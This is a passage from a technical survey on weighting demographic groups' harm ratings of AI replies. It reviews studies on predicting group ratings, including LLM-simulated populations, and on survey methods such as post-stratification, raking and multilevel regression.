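Personal weights didn't help new raters either. Fitting them to five of a rater's comparisons made predictions 1.2 percentage points worse than using the shared weights, and even fitting them to 50 brought no improvement over the shared weights. Personal weights also didn't reliably help on PRISM, although that dataset has far fewer comparisons per person. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial personal preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so their method can detect strong individual differences, but it could still miss weak ones or ones that take a different form.

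Bose and colleagues had reported better results for personal weights. When Eldagla and colleagues tested the earlier method, it predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons correctly but only 61% of new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the training data. According to a footnote, Bose and colleagues told Eldagla's group privately that a bug in the published data-preparation code had affected the original figures.

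These results seem to conflict with the large gain from individual embeddings in Gordon and colleagues' model. One likely explanation is that ratings reveal how strict someone is and comparisons don't. A rater who marks every reply one point more harmful than other people do will still prefer the same replies. Strictness affects whether a group's average rating crosses a threshold, so ratings may be more useful than comparisons for predicting that. Averaging the personal weights of many group members could also reveal a group difference too small to improve predictions for individuals, but someone would have to test that on groups directly.

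### Simulating groups when there are no ratings

Both kinds of model need ratings from members of every group. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this requirement by asking a language model to estimate how a country's population would divide among the possible answers to a survey question. An evaluator could in principle replace the survey question with "How harmful is this reply?", but Wu and colleagues tested the method only on opinion surveys, so it might be less accurate at predicting harm ratings.

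The method first chooses which demographic attributes to use. It always includes age and gender, and a language model decides whether education, religion and ethnicity are relevant to the question. For a question to Belgians about whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, the model added education and religion.

It then forms every combination of the chosen attributes and estimates how common each one is. Public statistics usually give the share of Belgians who are Christian and the share with higher education, but not the share who are both, so the method multiplies the shares as if the attributes were independent. It estimates, for example, that Christian men aged 15 to 64 with higher education make up 11.2% of the population.

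Multiplying can produce combinations that hardly exist, so a language model then removes those it classifies as implausible. For Belgium, it kept 29 groups, none of which were Muslims with higher education or Muslims aged 65 or over, though Belgium has both. Multiplying the shares would have put Muslims of working age with higher education at about 2% of the population. Wu and colleagues warn that the filter can exclude real minorities, and it seems to have done so in their own example.

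For each remaining group, a language model invents a typical member and writes up to three opinions that person might hold. The Christian man with higher education became Pieter, a 35-year-old software engineer in Brussels. In one version he thinks Germany often ignores smaller countries, and in another that its influence is about right. The method then gives a language model Pieter's background and one of these opinions, asks it the survey question, and records the probability it assigns to each answer.

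Finally, the method averages the answers in two steps. It averages the opinions within each group equally, so that a group doesn't count for more because the language model happened to write three opinions for it instead of two. Then it combines the groups with whatever weights the user chooses:

D_g(o) = (1 / m_g) Σ P_gk(o), summed over the group's m_g opinions

P(o) = Σ w_g D_g(o), summed over the groups

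P_gk(o) is the probability of answer o given opinion k in group g. Wu and colleagues publish the individual probabilities for a question put to people in Pakistan, about whether protecting the environment should come first even if it costs growth and jobs. Averaging them in two steps with equal group weights gives:

| Group (all Muslim) | Opinions | Completely agree | Mostly agree | Mostly disagree | Completely disagree |
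|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 15–64 | 2 | 19% | 39% | 27% | 15% |
| Women 15–64 | 3 | 34% | 30% | 17% | 19% |
| Men 65+ | 3 | 24% | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Women 65+ | 3 | 33% | 42% | 13% | 12% |
| Average of the four groups | | 27% | 33% | 24% | 16% |
| Real survey | | 30% | 30% | 23% | 16% |

(Wu and colleagues print a slightly different prediction of 28%, 32%, 23% and 17%, which matches a plain average of all eleven opinions.) When the researchers told the model only that the respondent was from Pakistan, it assigned 52% to "mostly agree".

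The match is impressive, but the invented people seem stereotyped. Three of the four are described as devout Muslims, and the fourth volunteers at her local mosque. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reproduce stereotypes and say its estimates shouldn't replace surveys or consultation with the people concerned.

### How close the simulated answers came

The Pakistani question is one of the method's successes. Across 2,088 questions and 131 countries, Wu and colleagues compared predicted and real answers with the Jensen–Shannon distance. For a prediction P and real answers Q, it is the square root of

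½ Σ P(o) ln(P(o) / M(o)) + ½ Σ Q(o) ln(Q(o) / M(o)), where M is the average of P and Q

The distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers is 0 when they match exactly and about 0.83 when they have no answers in common. The method's average distance was about 0.27, the same as between a real 50–50 split and a prediction of 85–15, so a typical prediction was still fairly inaccurate.

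| Language model | Country name only | Modular Pluralism | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights | Equal weights, one opinion per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.306 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.385 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0.396 |

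Modular Pluralism, an earlier method, averages the answers of several models trained on text from different communities, such as left-wing and right-wing news. The new method did better than Modular Pluralism with all four language models. These models are small by current standards, at 4 to 15 billion parameters. A larger model may not help, since the predictions were slightly worse when a model with 32 billion parameters invented the people and opinions.

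With Qwen2.5-7B, writing only one opinion per group raised the distance from 0.268 to 0.385, almost as bad as giving the model only the name of the country. A language model given one firm opinion tends to put most of its probability on the matching answer, but people who share an age, gender and religion disagree with one another.

Removing the demographic groups but keeping the variety of opinions did less damage, with distances between 0.30 and 0.31. So variation within groups mattered more than demographics here, as it did in Gordon and colleagues' model. On a subset of questions about health and the environment, however, the most harmful change was to use all five attributes for every question instead of choosing the relevant ones, and Mistral-7B did better with one opinion per group.

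A country's total can look right because errors about different groups cancel out. To check for this, Wu and colleagues used the original survey records to find how members of each group had answered, which was possible for 79% of the groups. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance was 0.267 for groups and 0.211 for the corresponding countries, so some errors cancel. Writing only one opinion per group raised the average for groups to 0.381. Chance must account for part of these distances, since a survey may include only a few people from a narrow group.

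Real survey answers can still be worth collecting. Wu and colleagues also tested an earlier method that trains the language model on real answers to other questions. With Mistral-7B, it did better than the simulated groups on the same questions (0.217 compared with 0.292, where lower is better), but it did worse with the other three models.

### Why equal weights predicted best

The method stores each group's predicted answers separately, so Wu and colleagues could try different weights without running the language model again. They compared population weights, equal weights and "inverse" weights, which give smaller groups slightly more weight. Equal weights did best overall, but never beat population weights by more than about 3% of the distance.

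Inverse weights gave almost the same results as equal weights because the two sets of weights are nearly identical. With n groups, a group whose population share is w gets an inverse weight of (1 − w) / (n − 1). In the Belgian example, the largest group gets 3.2% and the smallest 3.6%, compared with 3.4% for every group under equal weights.

It is odd that equal weights did better than population weights, because the target is the country's overall distribution of answers, and each group contributes to that in proportion to its size. If the predicted answers and group shares were all correct, population weights would reproduce the survey exactly. Equal weights can only do better because some of the predictions or shares are wrong.

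Wu and colleagues suggest that the method's predictions are less accurate for larger groups, so population weights give the most influence to the worst predictions. In low-income countries, predictions for the third of groups with the largest weights were 13.8% further from the survey results than predictions for the third with the smallest weights. But the correlation between weight and error was weak there (0.06) and practically zero in high-income countries. The correlation was stronger for the health and environment questions, reaching 0.14 in middle-income countries.

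This analysis also measured each group's error against the whole country's answers rather than the group's own. A group that disagrees with the rest of the country would therefore count as badly predicted even if the method predicted its views exactly.

Equal weights may also have done better because averaging cancels independent errors best when every prediction counts the same. In the Belgian example, population weights favor the largest groups so heavily that averaging the predictions for all 29 groups cancels such errors only about as well as averaging 15 or 16 with equal weights would. That could give equal weights a small advantage even if the method predicted large and small groups' ratings equally well.

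Wu and colleagues warn that their result doesn't make equal weighting generally right or fair, and that the weights should depend on what the estimate is for. Equal weights also favour the people whom the method splits into the most groups, as with group A's age bands. Thirteen of the 29 Belgian groups consist of people aged 65 or over, so equal weights give them 45% of the total weight, compared with 24% under the method's own population weights. Muslims get 14% instead of 2.5%, even after the filter has removed those with higher education.

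## Testing whether the group predictions are right

Before applying any weights, an evaluator can collect real ratings from members of each group on replies that the model has never seen, and compare those ratings with the predictions. The main quantity to check is the group mean, which *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) defines as the expected rating within a group. According to the paper, rare groups tend to receive few ratings, and a language model's estimates may be systematically wrong for some groups. A single accuracy figure for all raters can hide both problems.

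### How errors cancel in the combined rating

Suppose a model predicts the three groups' ratings of the reply in the running example, and the evaluator uses population weights:

| Group | Weight | Actual mean | Predicted mean | Error | Weight × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.12 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | −0.12 |
| Combined | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0 | 0 |

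The error in the combined rating is Σ w_g e_g, where e_g is the error for group g. Here it is zero, even though the model predicts a much lower harm rating for C than the group's actual rating. With equal weights the errors no longer cancel, and the combined rating is 1.17 instead of 1.37. An evaluator using the predictions to find the group that objects most would pick B instead of C.

Averaging the absolute error over all raters doesn't reveal the problem either. With the rater shares from the original example, the average is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22, which looks tolerable on a scale from 0 to 4. The evaluator therefore needs separate figures for each group. The average signed error shows whether the model makes a group seem more lenient or stricter than it is. The average absolute error also includes errors that go in different directions on different replies, which can cancel out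 in the signed average.

The measured ratings also contain errors. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that if a share p of a group objects to a reply and m randomly chosen members rate it, the measured share has a variance of p(1 − p) / m. For group C, where 80% object, ten raters give a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.13, so even a perfect prediction would typically seem to be off by about 13 percentage points.

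The evaluator can subtract this noise. Suppose the predicted shares for C have an average squared error of 0.030 on replies like this one. About 0.016 of that comes from having only ten raters, which leaves 0.014, or a typical error of 12 points. Without the correction, the model seems less accurate for small groups than for large ones even when it predicts both equally well.

### Replies on which the groups disagree

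Groups give similar ratings to most outputs, so a model that ignores groups can still score well. Suppose C agrees with everyone else on 90 out of 100 replies and rates the other ten a full point higher. A model that predicts the overall average for every group is off by 0.9 for C on those ten replies and correct on the rest. Its average error for C is only 0.09, even though it is wrong on every reply where C's weight could make a difference.

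The evaluator should therefore report errors separately for replies that divide the groups. Ideally, one set of raters is used to pick those replies and another to measure the errors. Otherwise the selection will favour replies on which a few unusual ratings happened to make the groups look far apart.

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, remove all differences between texts by comparing two people who gave the same comment opposite labels. They check whether the model predicts a higher probability of the label "hateful" for the person who chose it. A model that sees only the text must give both people the same probability, so any success has to come from information about the raters.

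### Whether the predicted spread is right

For a vote, the evaluator also needs to know what share of each group objects. Predicted shares are calibrated if they match the true shares on average. For example, on replies where the model predicts that 60% will object, an average of 60% of ratings should be objections. But a model can be calibrated for raters as a whole and wrong for every group. If the true shares are 55% in A, 65% in B and 85% in C, the average over raters is 0.7 × 55 + 0.2 × 65 + 0.1 × 85 = 60%. A prediction of 60% for every group is then correct overall but 25 points too low for C.

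*Labels have Human Values* (2026) sets a stricter goal called multi-calibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within each of several groups. Each group is a set of ratings that share a value-driven perspective, and a rating can belong to more than one group. Multi-calibration would also suit overlapping demographic groups, such as women and people over 50.

Besides checking calibration, the evaluator has to compare the predicted and actual answers reply by reply, for example with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If C objects to half of all replies, a model that predicts 50% for C every time is calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish one reply from another.

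Cross-entropy, a common alternative, can mislead. Xu and Jurgens cite work showing that it may penalise errors unevenly. Its lowest possible value also depends on how much people disagree. A perfect prediction scores 0.69 when a group splits 50–50 and 0.33 when it splits 90–10. Predictions for a group whose members often disagree will therefore look bad, however good the model is.

### What groups add once the model knows the person

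Researchers disagree about how much, if at all, demographic information improves predictions. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 111,780 ratings from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, made by 5,002 people. They started from the design in *Dealing with Disagreements*, in which all raters share a language model and each rater has a separate output layer. They added a layer for each group between the language model and the output layers, so that all women, for example, shared one layer. They tried gender, age, education and sexual orientation, one attribute at a time.

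Extra layers might help simply by making the network larger. The researchers therefore trained a third version in which they shuffled people among the groups while keeping the groups' sizes. They measured macro F1, an average over the "toxic" and "non-toxic" classes. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's uses of a label that were right) with recall (the share of the true cases it found). These are some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100:

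| Raters | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Nonbinary | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

No difference between models was statistically significant for any group. For nonbinary raters, the test couldn't have detected a moderate improvement, because there were only 23 and the scores varied by six or seven points between runs.

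Earlier research found that White raters were, on average, more likely to label African-American English as toxic. Expecting the same of every White rater would be the ecological fallacy named in the paper's title. Group averages can differ reliably even when individual ratings overlap almost completely. In the DIVE image ratings, Black raters gave higher harm scores than White raters in 57% of comparisons, so anyone who guessed from race alone which of two raters gave the higher score would be wrong 43% of the time.

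The result is also consistent with Gordon and colleagues' finding that group information reduced their model's error. They compared a model given the raters' groups with one given no information about the raters. Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether adding group information improves a model that has already learned from about 20 of a person's own ratings. Those ratings presumably reflect whatever influence the person's background has. Orlikowski and colleagues did not test averages over groups, which an evaluator needs.

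### Testing on people the model has never seen

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) blame the null result on the separate output layers, because 20 ratings are too few to train a layer for each person. Their own model has no such layers. It turns each rater's whole profile, including education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality, into a list of numbers. During training, a "contrastive" objective moves the lists of people who rated the same text closer together if they agreed and further apart if they didn't.

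This model reached an F1 of 0.645 on the toxicity data, compared with 0.543 for a model with separate layers and no demographics. On a hate-speech dataset, the scores were 0.725 and 0.608. Most of the advantage remained when Zhang and Çöltekin removed the contrastive objective and kept the profiles, with scores of 0.634 on the toxicity data and 0.681 on the hate-speech data.

However, the profiles may have helped the model partly by identifying individual raters. Zhang and Çöltekin made sure that no text appeared in both training and test data, but they didn't separate the raters. Judging by the paper's totals, all but one of the 2,263 people in the hate-speech test set had also supplied training data, as had about two thirds of those in the toxicity test set. A combination of six or more attributes can pick out one person, and the model could then learn how that person tends to rate. The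 comparison also lacks a model trained on individual ratings with the text alone, so it doesn't isolate what the profiles added.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 147,297 ratings from five tasks, including rating the politeness of emails and the safety of the DICES-350 conversations. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the rater, or both.

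When the test raters had also appeared in training, the attributes improved predictions somewhat and the identification number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. When the test raters were new, adding the attributes to the text brought a negligible gain. The attributes' gain for familiar raters came mainly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, which let the model recognise them.

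An evaluator should test the model on replies and raters that were not used in training. The ten raters from group C represent everyone else in C. If the same ten people appear in the test, the model may score well only because it has learned how those ten people rate.

### When demographics help with new raters

Cai and Zafarani kept raters and comments separate in this way and still found gains under some conditions. They divided a large hate-speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 ways. For each division, they compared a simple classifier that used only the text with one that also used demographics.

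Demographics tended to help more when raters mostly agreed about the training comments and disagreed about the test comments. With three possible labels ("hateful", "not hateful" and "unclear"), the correlation between the gain from demographics and the amount of disagreement was −0.32 for the training data and 0.26 for the test data. When Cai and Zafarani removed the "unclear" label, the correlation strengthened to −0.89 for the training data but fell to 0.01 for the test data. Gains also tended to be larger when the training set was larger and when the test raters' combinations of attributes had appeared in training. These properties of the data overlap, so the correlations don't show what causes the gains.

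Demographics gave only a modest benefit even in a favourable case. On one division, real demographics raised AUC from 64.7 to 66.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and shuffled demographics lowered it to 64.5. But another kind of model reached 78.0 on the same division using only the text. Demographics may have helped the first model partly because it made poor use of the comments' text. On a division with the opposite pattern of disagreement, demographics made no difference.

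Cai and Zafarani then built a model that uses demographics only when the text leaves it unsure:

final score = text score + α × demographic adjustment

The factor α is near 0 when the text-only model is confident and rises towards 1 as its predictions become less certain. With BERTweet as the text model, this raised AUC by 0.3 points on the hate-speech data and by 4.2 on POPQUORN, a dataset of offensive Reddit comments. Cai and Zafarani attribute the larger gain to POPQUORN's many contested comments. It may also be larger because POPQUORN's 262 raters appeared in both the training and test data. Holding some raters out would have left too few ratings.

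On both datasets, the adjustment helped mostly on comments that raters disagreed about, and it could make predictions worse where everyone agreed. Tahaei and Bergler (2025) also report that demographics helped most with contested examples in a sexism dataset. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues report that their DEM-MoE model got its strongest results on datasets with a lot of disagreement. An evaluator therefore needs enough contested replies to detect the benefit and enough ordinary ones to detect any harm.

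### Which attributes to include

Giving a model more attributes doesn't always improve its predictions. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) asked five language models how a person with certain attributes would rate a text. They tried every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets, without training the models on the ratings. For most tasks, they used a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses to measure agreement.

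On the toxicity data, Mistral-7B did best, with a kappa of 0.323 when the prompt mentioned LGBTQ+ status and political affiliation, up from 0.276 with no demographics. None of the five models did best with all eight attributes. On politeness, four of the models did best with no demographics, and adding race cut one model's kappa from 0.244 to 0.101.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks with one to three attributes, though there were exceptions, such as a model that rated sentiment best with five. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the full set of eight attributes, because there is only one such set but there are 28 pairs and 56 triples. The best of 56 triples will usually look good partly by luck. Sanghani, Azadi and colleagues (2025) trained their models on ratings in *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* and found that combining attributes improved results across four tasks,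 although a single attribute sometimes did best. An evaluator who picks attributes by trying many combinations should confirm the choice on fresh data.

*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) presents DiADEM, a network that learns how much to rely on each demographic attribute. Training penalises it for wrong individual predictions and for misjudging how much the ratings of an item vary. Race and age received the highest importance scores on both DICES and a dataset about political offence. On DICES, predicted and actual disagreement had a correlation of 0.75.

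That correlation shows that DiADEM can identify which conversations divide people. It doesn't show that the model correctly predicts which groups are on which side, or that the predicted amount of disagreement is right, since halving every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. The importance scores aren't group weights. A high score for race means that race helped to predict ratings, but it doesn't indicate how much any racial group should count.

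### Why group averages are easier to predict than people

Most of these studies scored predictions of individuals' ratings, but group weighting uses group averages. Suppose members of a group rate a reply 0.4 points higher on average than other people do, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3. If a model predicts one member's rating using other people's mean, its expected squared error is 1.3² + 0.4² = 1.85. A model that predicts the group's exact mean still has an error of 1.69, only 9% less. If the models instead predict the average rating of 40 members, most individual differences cancel, and the 1.69 falls to 1.69 / 40 = 0.04. The first model's error is then 0.04 + 0.4² = 0.20, and the second's is 0.04, about 80% less.

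In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict whether raters would find a post offensive, using DICES, POPQUORN and an international dataset called D3CODE. They explain the mixed results by their finding that no single attribute accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation among people rating the same item.

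The models received the text alone, the text with a demographic profile, or the text and profile with an instruction to reason about how the person's background might matter. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on offensive and inoffensive cases, and squared error measures the gap between the predicted and actual shares of people who took offence.

| Model and information | Individuals: balanced accuracy | Groups: balanced accuracy | Groups: squared error | All raters: squared error |
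|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, text only | 0.587 | 0.630 | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Prompted, with profile | 0.589 | 0.636 | 0.230 | 0.132 |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 0.588 | 0.639 | 0.235 | 0.128 |
| Trained, text only | 0.583 | 0.631 | 0.198 | 0.120 |
| Trained, with profile | 0.580 | 0.629 | 0.179 | 0.095 |
| Trained, with reasoning | 0.565 | 0.628 | 0.181 | 0.075 |

Profiles did little for individual predictions but reduced the squared error for groups, and reduced it more for all raters together. Some of that reduction may come from making the answers vary, whether or not they reflect real group differences. A text-only model receives the same input for every rater, so it will tend to give everyone the same yes or no, which makes the predicted share 0% or 100%. If 40% of people take offence, a prediction of 0% has a squared error of 0.16. A prediction of 30% has an error of only 0.01,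 even if the model is wrong about who takes offence. Balanced accuracy for groups, which needs only a yes-or-no answer for each group, hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues also report larger gains on contested posts, but they asked each model to estimate what share of people in general would take offence. With prompting and reasoning, demographics reduced the squared error of that estimate by 0.026 on posts that split raters roughly evenly and by 0.014 on others. The larger gain therefore doesn't show that the models predicted groups better on contested posts.

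A more direct test checked whether the models could predict if a group would react to a particular post more strongly or more mildly than it usually does. The researchers took each group's average rating for a post, subtracted the average of all raters, and then subtracted the group's usual difference from everyone else. Only the prompted models that reasoned about demographics predicted the direction significantly better than chance, and by less than four percentage points. The models were better at recognising which groups are stricter in general.

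### When to stop

If a model knows only how strict each group usually is, group weights can do very little. Its prediction for group g is then a common rating u(x) plus a fixed amount s_g, and the combined rating is

Σ w_g (u(x) + s_g) = u(x) + Σ w_g s_g

The last term is the same for every reply, so changing the weights shifts all the ratings by the same amount. This is equivalent to moving the cut-off for "harmful" and cannot change which of two replies is rated worse. An evaluator should therefore compare the group predictions with this simple model, using new replies and new raters. If the group predictions are no better, or if a model trained with shuffled groups does just as well, they contain no usable information about how groups react to particular replies, and the evaluator should stop using them.

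Predictions that pass may still be too inaccurate for the chosen weights. To check, the evaluator can compute each verdict twice with those weights, once from real group averages and once from predicted ones, and count how many verdicts differ. The evaluator can then count how many verdicts change when the chosen weights replace the implicit ones, using only real averages. If prediction errors change more verdicts than the new weights do, the evaluator has no good reason to rely on the predictions.

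The limit on each group's error needs to be set before the results come in. Xu and Jurgens observe that most fairness checks in this field report differences between groups without saying what would count as fair, so there is no standard limit to adopt. Groups with larger weights need stricter limits because their errors shift the combined rating more. An error of 0.8 for group C shifts it by 0.12 at a weight of 15% and by 0.27 at a weight of one third.

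A group's predictions also fail the test if there is too little data to check them. With ten raters from C, the 95% margin on one reply is about 0.8 points, which is too wide to rule out an error as large as the one in the example. If only C fails, the evaluator can keep the predictions for A and B, but people from C would have to rate the replies themselves, because dropping C would shift its weight to the other two groups.

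## Setting weights to match a population

Once an evaluator has a reliable rating from each group, they must decide how much each group should count. A common choice is to match a population, so that a group making up 15% of a country's residents gets 15% of the weight. Pollsters do something similar because poll respondents rarely mirror the public, and the same methods work for ratings.

### Post-stratification

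Post-stratification sorts raters into groups after they have finished the job. Every rater i in group g then gets the weight

w_i = P_g / S_g

Here P_g is the group's share of the population and S_g is its share of the raters. In the running example, the weights are:

| Group | Mean rating | Share of the raters | Share of the population | Weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
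| B | 1.4 | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
| C | 2.0 | 10% | 15% | 1.50 |

(These weights apply to individual raters, so unlike group weights they don't sum to one.) Multiplying a group's share of the raters by its members' weight gives its population share, so the weighted mean is

0.60 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 2.0 = 0.42 + 0.35 + 0.30 = 1.07

The pooled mean was 0.97, so the reply now counts as harmful. In general, switching to population weights changes the mean by Σ (P_g − S_g) m_g, where m_g is the mean rating of group g. If all groups have the same mean, the change is zero, however unrepresentative the raters are. An evaluator who already has a prediction for each group can skip the individual weights and use the population shares as group weights.

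The method assumes that the members of a group who took the job rate as the rest of the group would. In *balance*, a guide to Meta's software for weighting surveys, Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) describe a famous poll in which this kind of assumption failed. In 1936 the magazine Literary Digest asked 10 million Americans how they would vote for president, and about 2.4 million replied. The magazine predicted a decisive win for Alfred Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won 62% of the votes. The mailing lists missed many poorer people, and weighting by income might have reduced that error. But people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were also more willing to reply, and demographic weights can't correct for this when people who reply differ from people in the same group who don't.

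The same could happen with ratings of harmful text. If the members of group C who find slurs most upsetting avoid these rating jobs, the remaining ten raters will be too lenient, and raising their weight won't add the missing opinions.

Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, describes a partial check on survey weights. His team compared weighted answers from a survey of New Yorkers with census figures not used in the weighting, such as the percentage of residents who own their home. An evaluator could likewise ask raters a few questions for which the whole population's answers are known. If the raters' weighted answers still differ from the population's, their weighted ratings may differ too.

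The evaluator must recalculate the weights for every new set of raters. Gelman reports that the weight for men, relative to women, ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 across seven polls with identical designs in the week before the 1988 American election. The weights differed because each sample happened to contain a different mix of respondents.

### Raking when only the totals are known

To post-stratify by gender and age together, the evaluator needs to know how many people in the population belong to each combination of gender and age group. Official statistics sometimes give only separate totals for each attribute. In that case, the evaluator can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match one attribute's totals, then the next attribute's, and repeats until the weights match all the totals.

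Suppose an invented population is 50% women and 45% people aged 50 or over, while the 100 raters include only 40 women and 30 people in the older age range:

| | Women under 50 | Women 50+ | Men under 50 | Men 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| After matching gender | 37.5 | 12.5 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| After matching age | 29.1 | 19.3 | 25.9 | 25.7 |
| After repeating both steps | 30 | 20 | 25 | 25 |

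Matching age slightly disturbs the match for gender, so the steps need repeating. Each woman aged 50 or over ends up with a weight of 2, and each man under 50 with a weight of 0.625.

Raking matches the totals for each trait but not necessarily for combinations of traits. In the real population, women aged 50 or over might make up 25% instead of 20%, with the same totals for gender and age. Raking can't correct this difference because it preserves the association between gender and age among the raters. An evaluator who cares about an intersectional group therefore needs that group's actual population share.

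*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a test of whether language models share South Korean social values, surveyed 6,174 Korean citizens over the age of 19 and collected an average of 219 answers to each of about 4,000 questions. People aged 60 or over made up 11.47% of the respondents but 19.96% of the population. The researchers used a simpler shortcut to set the weights. They calculated one weight for each combination of age and gender, and others for education, region and income, then multiplied them together.

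Unlike raking, this method doesn't recheck the totals. For example, if older people in the sample also tend to have low incomes, an older person on a low income gets extra weight twice for partly the same shortage.

The weights made little difference to the results. A model's main score is the average share of Koreans who chose the model's answer, and weighting changed none of the seven models' scores by more than 0.004. Google's PaLM-2 scored highest both before weighting (0.330) and after (0.331). But an average over thousands of questions can hide larger changes on individual ones.

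### What weighting costs in precision

Unequal weights make the combined rating less precise. Sarig and colleagues explain a standard measure of this loss, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

and it estimates how many equally weighted raters would give the same precision. With population weights, the 100 raters in the running example have

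n_eff = 100² / (70 × 0.86² + 20 × 1.25² + 10 × 1.50²) ≈ 95

With equal group weights, each member of A gets a weight of 0.48, each member of B 1.67 and each member of C 3.33. The effective sample size, calculated from the unrounded weights, is then only about 55.

If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 within every group, the standard error of the combined rating is 0.13 with population weights and 0.18 with equal weights. The population-weighted mean of 1.07 therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 0.26, and these ratings are not enough to establish whether the whole population's mean is above 1. There is stronger evidence that weighting raises the mean, by 0.10 with a margin of error of about 0.06. This margin is smaller because the weighted and unweighted means use the same ratings and share most of their error.

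The loss of effective ratings depends on how far the weights depart from the mix of raters. If the evaluator had recruited equal numbers from A, B and C, equal weights would cause no loss, while population weights would leave about 75 effective ratings out of 100. So it helps to choose the weights before recruiting. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the ratings, so it is only approximate here.

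Some analysts cap extreme weights to limit the loss of precision, but a cap also moves an under-represented group's influence back towards its share of the raters.

### Multilevel regression for small groups

When some combinations of attributes (cells) have few raters or none, an evaluator can use multilevel regression with post-stratification. The method fits a model with partial pooling to predict the average rating in every cell, then averages the predictions, weighting each by its cell's share of the population. The formula v(x) = Σ w_g ŷ_g(x) with population weights does the same averaging, so an evaluator who uses it to combine group predictions is already using a version of the method.

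*Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) tested the first step on a Korean survey of media use, with 14 cells formed by sex and age. With 100 respondents, the multilevel model estimated the cells about as accurately as plain cell averages did with roughly 400. At the smallest sample sizes, raking sometimes couldn't match its target totals. However, the multilevel model's uncertainty intervals were too narrow, so they included the true value less often than they should have.

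Kim also tried simulated respondents generated by two language models. Their answers showed no reliable advantage over the multilevel model when used as a starting estimate or corrected for their average errors. But when Kim added the answers to the multilevel model as an extra predictor, estimates improved for cells without any real respondents. This happened at every sample size with one language model, but only at the smallest sizes with the other. This last test was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

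Multilevel regression and raking can give different answers from the same data. In *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a survey of 4,364 Twitter users, all women married to men. In the sample, 46% of the women had kept their surname. Adjusting the sample to match the American population by age, education, state and decade of marriage lowered the estimate to 29% with multilevel regression and 26% with raking.

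The regression estimate was more precise, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points compared with 2.1 for raking, which gave some women more than 30 times the average weight. Neither method explicitly adjusted for combinations of education and decade of marriage, but raking happened to match the population on them, while regression matched it less well.

Partial pooling also weakens the weights that the evaluator has chosen. Gelman shows that it has roughly the same effect as moving every rater's weight back towards 1. In the running example, the simple pooling formula used earlier changes the group means from 0.7, 1.4 and 2.0 to 0.72, 1.29 and 1.58. With population weights, the combined rating is then

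0.60 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 1.29 + 0.15 × 1.58 ≈ 0.99

and the reply no longer counts as harmful. On paper group C still has 15% of the weight, but its ten raters determine only about 11% of the result. A fuller multilevel model would pool towards a centre that depends less on the largest group, and would give 1.05. For borderline replies, the evaluator should report the result both with and without pooling.

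### PAIR: copying ratings before training

Weights can also change the data that a classifier learns from. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes copying ratings from under-represented groups until the training data have the same mix of groups as the population. The method calculates each rating's post-stratification weight, multiplies all the weights by a constant and rounds them to whole numbers. A rating with a final weight of 2 appears twice in the training data.

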